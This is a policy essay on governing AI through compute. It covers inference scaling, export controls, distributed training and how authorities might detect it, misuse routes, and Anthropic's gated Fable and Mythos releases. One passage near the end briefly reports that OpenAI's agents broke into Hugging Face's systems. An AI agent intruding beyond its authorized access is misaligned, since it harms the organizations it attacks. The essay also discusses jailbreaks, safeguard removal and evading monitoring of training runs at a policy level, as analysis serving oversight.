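Inference scaling weakens the link between a model's training compute and what it can do. But the formula adds the same bonus to every model that gets the same increase in inference, so equal increases don't change which model is strongest. A developer with the largest training run and plenty of chips stays ahead, and a threshold of 10^26 still identifies the leading laboratories. Ord therefore recommends adjusting thresholds rather than abandoning them. Thresholds are much worse at identifying a smaller model that someone runs intensively on a few important tasks, which could include an attack.

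Export controls can become more valuable when models use more compute at run time. If a Chinese laboratory copies an American model exactly but has a sixteenth of the chips, it can run only a sixteenth as many agents, or the same number with a sixteenth of the compute each. By Ord's formula, the second option is like having a seventh of the training compute (16^0.7 ≈ 7). Distillation can help a laboratory catch up in training, but it doesn't supply the chips to run the resulting model. If agents also do much of the research, a shortage of chips will slow the development of the next model too.

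Even the richest companies can't get as much compute as they want. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still couldn't meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Controls meant to limit the number of agents need to account for chips' memory as well as their computing power, though. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A measure such as total processing performance would not capture much of that difference because it leaves out memory.

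In the revised report, Ord nevertheless expects export controls, customer checks and data-center monitoring to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI. Copies of a model can run in many small data centers, so more companies can supply the necessary compute and fewer users depend on a giant site. This is consistent with the argument about agents, because export controls can still limit how many agents a state or large company runs. Inference scaling therefore makes export controls more useful in a race, though not against misuse.

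When a model needs more compute at run time, a stolen or downloaded copy is also less useful to someone with few chips. Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times more compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many. That would reduce the immediate harm from a leaked model or a successful secret project. The protection is weak against a thief who needs good answers to only a few questions, and it fades as inference gets cheaper. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold each year, which would offset a hundredfold increase in two to three years.

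### Rules for running a model

If more of a model's ability comes from how people run it, regulators could try to govern that stage directly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no comprehensive framework for doing so. The author's follow-up, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, sorts twenty possible mechanisms into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Based on technology already in commercial use |
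|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting tokens, identifying customers, recording the region that serves a request | 4 of 6 |
| Verification | Signing agents' actions, exposing a model's reasoning, proving which model gave an answer | 4 of 7 |
| Enforcement | Filtering outputs, limiting each customer's usage, suspending access | 7 of 7 |

A regulator could therefore demand many of these measures soon. For example, providers already count tokens to bill their customers. Proof that a particular model produced a particular answer is much further off. Cryptographic methods can provide this proof for small models but are far too slow and costly for the largest ones.

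A mechanism in commercial use may still fail against an opponent. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because most depend on an honest operator. These are one researcher's judgments. A second person independently checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

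The mechanisms are therefore most promising against ordinary misuse of commercial services. They could also help a company supervise its own agents, if it wants to. They can't reassure the United States about what a Chinese state laboratory is running, or China about an American one, and they can't control a hidden project. They also don't cover downloaded models, because there is no provider to count tokens or suspend the account. Someone who retrains a downloaded model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Ansari's fallback for such cases is to control the chips themselves, but most of the hardware proposals were designed to monitor training.

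A legal threshold for inference would be harder to draw than one for training. As Ord explains, existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, whereas an inference threshold would have to identify dangerous uses. A developer can calculate a single total for a model's training compute, but inference compute varies with every user and task. Ten million tokens could be one agent breaking into a network or ten thousand ordinary answers, and a user could divide a large job among several accounts or providers. To tell these cases apart, a provider would often have to look at what its customers were doing. Ansari warns that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training runs. An inference threshold would also become outdated as models came to need fewer tokens for the same work.

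Ord considers a compromise that would keep the 10^26 threshold but add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Developers now routinely train models to reason at length, so the lower threshold could apply to most new models.

Regulators could instead keep applying the rules to the model and require developers to test it with a large inference budget. The European code of practice for general-purpose models already tells developers to take inference compute into account. The cost is manageable for a standard set of tests. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks would cost about $3,600.

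Harder tests require more tokens. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software, twenty times the budget AISI used in its own cyber runs. Because inference keeps getting cheaper, many users may be able to afford a budget that seemed unrealistic when the model was released a year earlier. Developers would therefore have to repeat the tests at larger budgets for as long as people used the model, even if nobody trained it further.

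## How training across many sites weakens monitoring

Satellite images, power records and permits can reveal a large training run because developers have had to put most of the chips in one place. Distributed training loosens that requirement by spreading the training of one model across chips at several sites, joined by ordinary or long-distance networks. If the sites were small enough, none would look unusual from outside.

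### Why a training run needed one building

In each step of training, many copies of the model process different pieces of data, and each copy computes an update to the parameters. The chips average these updates and apply the result to every copy before starting the next step. An update is about as large as the model, so the chips have to exchange a huge amount of data at every step.

Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data center tens of gigabytes, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second, less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 in the usual way over such connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of its roughly 235,000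 updates would take eight days to send.

Large models need even more communication because they don't fit on one chip. Developers split them across many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results within each training step. Mixture-of-experts models also spread their specialised subnetworks, called experts, across different chips. Nvidia points out that tokens have to travel to these experts at every layer, so small delays add up.

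The chips also have to keep pace with one another, because a training step can't finish until the slowest chip does. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Staff in a data center can replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. That is much harder if the chips belong to strangers. In a run that Avraham and colleagues organised over the internet, participants left 607 times in 40 days.

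### Training with less communication

In 2023, Google DeepMind published a way around much of this called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which has since grown into a family of methods. Each site trains its own copy of the model separately for many steps. It then calculates how the copy's weights have changed since the round began, compresses those changes and shares them. The sites average the changes, update their copies and begin another round.

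Compared with sharing full updates at every step, traffic falls by roughly

steps between exchanges × compression

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model of the same name, which contributors trained over the internet in return for rewards. The sites trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed their updates 146-fold, so they exchanged about 4,400 times less data than if they had shared uncompressed updates after every step.

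The copies of the model diverge while they train separately, so the averaged model is a little worse than one trained normally. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a normal one. Nobody has tested the method near that scale.

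Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Much of the work is generating answers, which each site can do on its own with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, and the sites generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model. As laboratories spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning, less of the total has to be in one place.

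### A company's own sites and the open internet

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two situations that policy debates often confuse: a company linking several of its own data centers, and what they call decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their chips over the internet. The technology is similar, but the consequences for monitoring are very different.

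Large companies already train models across several data centers. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5, and Google did it for Gemini 1.5. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart at more than 96% of the speed it got from a single site. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks for clusters too large for one building.

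The main reason to spread a training run across many sites is to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fiber. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers and at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, because long links can fail and need permits from many authorities.

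The sites in such a network would be easy to find, since even the smallest in the example would use 300 megawatts, nearly twice as much as Huawei's data center in Horinger. It would be harder to tell which sites were working together, because newer training methods don't need the special cables that might have revealed this. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centers can supply. In Google's tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

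### What people have trained over the internet

Decentralised projects often advertise the number of parameters in their models, which is a poor measure of how much training took place. The compute estimates in the table therefore use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The figures for Orion-100B come from Cruz's *Orion-100B*, those for Pluralis-8B from Avraham and colleagues, and the others from Lidin and colleagues.

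| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Reported efficiency | Full training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% of time spent computing | Yes |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | First run of a continuing project |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% of time spent computing | Yes |
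| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of the efficiency of a data center | Yes |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | About 65% of the speed of a data center | No, a two-day test |

The efficiency figures measure different things. A site can spend 94.5% of its time computing and still lose some of the benefit of that computation when its copy of the model diverges from the copies at other sites.

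Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs by compute:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 20 times below the European threshold and 200 times below the American ones. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B, a centrally trained model from 2023 that was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. The result is far from the frontier, but it shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model of that size. Consilience 40B did much worse, scoring 24.2%, about what guessing would give.

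Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less compute. Cruz describes it as a test of whether the system works, and its organisers stopped training after about two days to save money. At the reported speed of 9,000 tokens a second, its 48 chips would need nearly four years to process as much data as Covenant-72B did. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model it trained in July 2025, but parameter count alone can't establish that claim because it doesn't show how much compute the training used.

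None of these projects tried to hide. Covenant recorded its participants on a public blockchain, and Pluralis ran a public dashboard. The runs are good evidence that the training methods work, but we can learn almost nothing from them about whether a secret run of the same kind would escape notice.

Companies also still had some control over these runs. Kryś and colleagues worry that no single person or company could stop a fully decentralised run, but they note that nobody had built such a system by 2025. Covenant's sites exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, and Pluralis used a central service to admit new participants. A court order to Cloudflare or Pluralis might have disrupted the training.

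### Whether decentralised runs can catch up

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute that trained Grok 4. Covenant-72B, completed a few months later, used about the same fraction. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

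Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade, mainly because the projects will struggle to gather enough chips. Companies that can afford a large data center have little reason to use a less efficient method, so it is left to smaller organisations and volunteers. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. Renting the chips for a run of Grok 4's size would cost more than twice that at 2024 prices.

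Past projects suggest how large a training run on participants' own computers could get. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on people's home computers, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a network could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to cross the European threshold but not the American ones. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same investment in AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, several times larger than Grok 4's. Bitcoin attracts that investment because it pays its participants, so the size of the gap in monitoring may depend less on technology than on whether a training network can pay as much.

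Even if the gap lasts, a project with a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute could train an equally capable model after three years without adding chips, provided that algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The paper itself warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. Mueller's argument would be strong if any collection of computers could train a leading model, but for now scattered chips are a poor substitute for a large data center. Governments can still watch most of the compute that matters for training leading models.

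### How authorities could find a scattered run

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulation to conclude that developers could exceed the draft treaty's limit on training by spreading a run across unregistered sites, though at a higher cost than in one data center. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and its estimates become less certain as the runs get larger. Rahman also rated six possible responses:

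| Response | Against companies and private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
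| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

These are the judgments of one researcher, Rahman, who works at the same institute as the treaty's drafters. But the general pattern is plausible, because the highest-rated responses take advantage of the fact that a scattered training run needs extra chips and people.

Chip tracking benefits most directly, because spreading out a run wastes compute. The organisers have to obtain more chips than they would for a single data center, and each purchase is another chance to detect them through a registry. It would also be a warning if many chips stopped reporting their locations at once. The registry would still miss smuggled chips and older ones that nobody had recorded.

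A memory limit would make a hidden run less efficient. The draft treaty requires clusters to be registered based on their processing speed alone, but how large a model a site can train depends on its memory. Rahman proposes registering any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow, and estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 FLOP by about half. Ordinary research workstations would stay below the limit. If a memory limit isn't enough, Barnett suggests reducing the permitted size of unregistered clusters, but inspectors would then have to track many more harmless machines.

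Experts disagree about whether network activity would reveal training spread across many sites. Barnett thinks internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade them. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies might detect linked workloads if they shared information. Rahman expects very little from either approach. That pessimism seems justified for small sites, because these training methods are designed to reduce the traffic a provider would look for.

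Conventional intelligence work is more promising. A run at hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman suggests using the American securities regulator's programme as a model, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the Senate has passed, would reward reports of illegal chip exports but not of unauthorised training. Investigators could also trace payments, and inspecting one site might produce evidence about the others. To stop the run, though, they would have to act on several sites at once, because methods like Google's let training continue when a site drops out.

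Any crackdown on decentralised training would also affect people with good reasons to train models together. Kryś and colleagues mention owners of private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, who might contribute to a model without giving their data to a central organisation. Clark, in *Import AI 439*, calls decentralised training "a political technology" because it could let universities and governments pool their chips instead of depending on a handful of companies.

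### Known laboratories, export controls and secret projects

Distributed training hardly changes the oversight of known laboratories. They have no reason to waste compute on thousands of tiny sites, and their large sites remain visible. Training thresholds count operations at every site, so a run split between Ohio and Texas carries the same duties as a run in one building, though a regulator would need records from both places to check the total. The larger effect is that power shortages or a pause in data-center permits are less likely to slow the race, since companies can build elsewhere and link the sites.

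These laws are harder to apply to decentralised projects. If many contributors eventually trained a model above the European threshold together, officials would have to decide who the developer was. For now, each project has an organiser officials could hold responsible.

Distributed training weakens export controls somewhat, because part of the case for them is that China can't gather enough chips in one place for a leading training run. Eight sites the size of Horinger would together have 56% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 37% after Epoch AI's 1.5-fold penalty. Google has also combined different generations of its own chips in one run without loss of quality, which suggests that a Chinese developer might make better use of a mixed stock of chips. Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to stay relevant, because linking sites doesn't create chips and American companies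 can link their sites too. They suggest focusing the controls more on chips' memory and on the links inside a server, which matter even when the connections between sites are slow.

Training across many sites weakens caps on training the most. The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s on the assumption that each works alone. Contributors have already trained Covenant-72B openly over the internet, using nearly half as much compute as the treaty would allow anyone. Lowering the cap as algorithms improve would let even smaller networks reach it.

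Satellites and power records would be of little use in finding such a project, so inspectors would depend on chip registries, purchase records and informants. These could work well against a company, because a run spread across many sites leaves more of a trail than one in a single hidden building. They are weaker against a state, whether its hidden project uses one site or many. The treaty's restrictions on research would come too late to contain the methods that Google, Covenant and others have already published.

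## What stands between a malicious actor and a dangerous model

Training a model in secret across many sites takes many chips and a skilled team. Someone who wants AI's help to break into a network or make a weapon usually doesn't need to do this, because others have already trained capable models. The table lists the ways a malicious actor could get one.

| Route | Compute the actor needs | Compute lever that could notice or stop it |
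|---|---|---|
| Train a general model | About 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match a good open model of early 2026, and 5 × 10^26 or more for a leading one | Export controls, cloud customer checks, monitoring of large sites |
| Train a specialised model | Around 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Cloud customer checks, if the threshold is very low |
| Adapt an existing model | Usually less than 10^23 FLOP | Almost none |
| Download an open-weight model | No training, and from one gaming chip to a few dozen data-center chips to run it | None at the time of use, though export controls can delay some developers |
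| Use a company's service | No chips of its own, and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on the company's chips for a long task | None, though the company can see the requests |
| Steal a model's weights | No training, and perhaps a few dozen chips to run a copy | None |

The lower figure for a general model comes from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than an eightieth of Grok 4's. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, although the margins of error overlap. Running at a third of their peak 8-bit speed, 750 H100s could do the computation used to train Kimi K2.5 in four and a half months. A state or a rich criminal group might be able to rent them, but training a similar model would also take experienced researchers and many trial runs, whereas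 anyone can download Kimi K2.5 for free.

The figure for a service assumes a 400-billion-parameter model processes 50 million tokens, the limit in some of AISI's cyber tests. Compute controls are strongest against training a general model, the route a malicious actor has the least reason to take.

Training-compute thresholds don't solve this problem. Epoch AI estimates that other leading open models from the second half of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, were trained with between 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Like Kimi K2.5, they fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so their developers have extra duties only if the European Commission designates the models individually.

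### How soon everyone gets a leading capability

By most recent measures, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by well under a year. Epoch AI found that they lagged in general capability by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.

The lag in hacking ability may be longer. AISI's July range of four to seven months comes from its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two Chinese open models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gave the second comparison less weight because it had fewer such simulations. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of a newer version,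 GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

A sudden advance could break the pattern. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had recorded, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict when open models will match them. CAISI, the US government's testing center, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models.

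Smaller models later bring similar abilities to ordinary computers, which customer checks and data-center monitoring can't cover. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The practical lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The chip also has far too little memory for the largest open models, whose weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes.

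Running costs offer little protection either. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

### Adapting and copying models

An attacker can train a downloaded model further if it isn't quite good enough. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. For Kimi K2.5, 1% would be 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 16 days on 64 H100s. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if the released version can't.

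Developers can also change their own models' abilities a great deal through further training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced "emergent cyber capabilities" in GLM-5.3 and said that it had kept GLM-5.2's base model and that every gain came from later training. A regulator who tested only the first model built on each base would have missed the change.

Distillation can take even less compute. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters learns from 800,000 of a stronger model's answers, each 5,000 tokens long. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) = 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could complete in less than two weeks. No chip registry or compute threshold would detect that. The company that supplies the answers has a better chance of detecting it, because it can see which accounts are requesting so many.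 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that none of the European Union, the United States and Britain had set up an independent technical check on whether developers were using distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

Distillation matters for misuse mainly because it helps open models catch up. If it closes about half of the American lead, as the Institute for Progress estimates, stopping it completely would gain American companies about six months, as much as a fourfold increase in their compute gap with Chinese rivals. Protecting a service against distillation could therefore delay the spread of dangerous capabilities as much as a major tightening of export controls.

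### Specialised models

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy confuses the compute used to train a language model with the danger the model poses. Its examples include models with only millions of parameters, which the Ukrainian military runs on small computers with about a fourteenth of an H200's power. These examples are good evidence that limits on compute can't stop every military use of AI. They are weaker evidence about long cyber attacks, since nobody has shown that a model that small can plan and carry one out.

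Biology is a more worrying case. xTrimoPGLM, the protein model that exceeded the revoked American threshold for biological models, used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. 750 H100s could do that much computation in two weeks. The training compute of leading biological models has been growing two- to fourfold a year, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, so a fixed threshold would cover more of them over time.

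But compute is a poor guide to what these models can do. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes the gains from scale as modest or inconsistent, and reports that experts suspect a shortage of data matters more than a shortage of chips. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that single-purpose tools still outperformed large biological models on specific tasks. The large models also struggled to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, which suggests they are a less immediate danger than models that can hack.

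A strict compute limit would also hinder a lot of useful research. In the database behind Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, most models help design proteins, drugs or genetic sequences. A smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens and is of particular concern for biosecurity. A rule aimed at that group would need to be based on a model's purpose and abilities, which regulators can't determine from a count of operations.

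European law might already cover some biological models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, find the AI Act ambiguous about whether it covers models such as ESM3, which works with many kinds of proteins. They would like the Act to require developers of such models to assess and reduce the risks of misuse.

Controls on data may be more precise than controls on chips. The developers of ESM3 and another biological model, Evo 2, left some viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But many biological models are open and researchers often fine-tune them, so this protection may not last. GovAI described the safeguards as fragile, although it thought the risk from the model it examined was most likely low.

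### What a head start is worth

Compute governance can still help against misuse by keeping a new capability scarce for a while. If only a few companies can afford to train a model that finds serious software flaws, they can let defenders use it before attackers have anything as good. For this reason, AISI regards the time open models take to catch up as time to prepare. The companies must also keep the weights secure and give defenders early access, and a shortage of chips doesn't ensure either.

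Export controls can lengthen the head start because many of the leading open models are Chinese. By the Institute for Progress's figures, the November rule on remote access would add about two months to the American lead. If open models fell behind by the same amount, their lag in cyber ability would grow from six or seven months to eight or nine. The controls wouldn't delay open releases by American companies, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

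Whether a lag of that length is enough depends on how fast defenders can work:

time to spare = lag of open models − time to get access, find flaws, write fixes and install them

Suppose the lag is six months and defenders get access immediately. If they take two months to find the flaws, one to write fixes and two to install them, they finish a month before attackers get an equally good open model. If the lag were two months longer, they would have three months to spare. But even then, a hospital that takes a year to update its machines would be exposed.

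Software suits this strategy because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. A defender who runs the model on a program can find many of them before an attacker does, and one fix protects everybody who installs it. Defenders can also check their own code legally and openly, whereas attackers often have to work without seeing the code.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, though. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding a flaw before attackers do therefore doesn't protect users in the time between the fix's publication and its installation. Software makers would have to shorten that gap or keep the details private until the update is ready.

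Biological defence is much slower. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. Defenders also can't search for a future attacker's pathogen the way they search their own code for flaws, so they may not know what to prepare for. A six-month delay could allow governments to improve checks on laboratory orders, but it wouldn't be enough to redesign ventilation in public buildings or build new vaccine factories. Better ventilation and more vaccine factories would protect against many diseases, including natural ones, so governments could start on both without waiting for a dangerous model.

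The delay from compute controls is most useful if defenders have a list of tasks they can finish in months, because without that work the controls only postpone the harm.

### Controls on who may use a model

A company that offers its model only as a service can block requests, suspend accounts and withdraw the model without knowing how many chips the customer has.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 as two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. This gives defenders a head start while letting everyone else use the model's other abilities.

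Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards that use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block apparent attempts at hacking. The company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It accepts that users will sometimes find a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, and worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. By the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to help it detect and study jailbreaks.

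The US government's June directive, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone, was a much blunter control. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of a copy of the letter, and an American official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent it. Anthropic's statement describes the same demand, which also covered the company's own foreign employees.

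The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and less capable models and found they could do the same. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series whose previous version anyone could download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld a capability that attackers already had.

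Four members of Congress from both parties raised this possibility in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law didn't require one.

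The legal basis was also new. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help a foreign country's military intelligence. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and had long advised that remote use of software was not an export. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights stay in the United States while people everywhere use the model's capabilities. At least one customer sued.

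Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models at the end of June, according to his announcement, quoted by Fox Business. Slaughter and May report that non-American organisations still faced restrictions on Mythos. These probably came from Anthropic's own access programme, which it was expanding in coordination with the government.

The episode shows that the government can cut off a hosted model within hours, far faster than any export control on chips takes effect. But nationality is a poor test of danger, since the order would have barred a Canadian nurse from using Fable 5 while letting an American criminal continue. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law.

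Vetting customers by what they need the model for is more sensible. Anthropic kept its two versions when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, November 2026). A dishonest employee at an approved organisation could still misuse Mythos, but Anthropic would at least know which organisation to ask.

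### Barriers before and after the service

All these controls fail if someone steals the weights. A thief gets the newest capability at once, without the months of delay that protect defenders from open models. The theft uses almost no compute, so it would leave no trace in chip sales or training reports. The size of the files helps a little, because a company can gain time to notice a theft by restricting how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights. Copying 1,000 gigabytes takes about 37 hours at 60 megabits a second and three months at 1 megabit a second.

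Compute governance can indirectly help protect model weights from theft. Laws that use a compute threshold to pick out leading developers can require them to secure their models, and a few large sites are easier to guard than hundreds of small ones. The most capable thieves are probably states, which can also recruit insiders, so a company may not be able to keep them out on its own.

The decision to publish a model's weights matters even more, because no one can reverse it. Safeguards built into the model offer little protection once the weights are public, and AISI found that refusals hardly hindered its tests of recent open models. Testing before release is therefore worth far more than testing afterwards. The American government's voluntary reviews leave out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That government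 also has little influence over what a laboratory in Beijing publishes.

Withholding weights also hurts defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replied that a criminal gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points can be true, since a company with skilled security staff benefits from an open model much sooner than a hospital with none. A developer could preserve some of the benefits of openness by letting defenders use a model privately for several months before publishing it.

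A biological attacker also needs materials, which no AI model can supply by itself. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening can stop an attacker whether the advice came from a stolen model, a downloaded one or a textbook, and it doesn't weaken as training gets cheaper. For screening to work well, governments would have to get every supplier to screen orders and keep the checks up to date as design tools improve.
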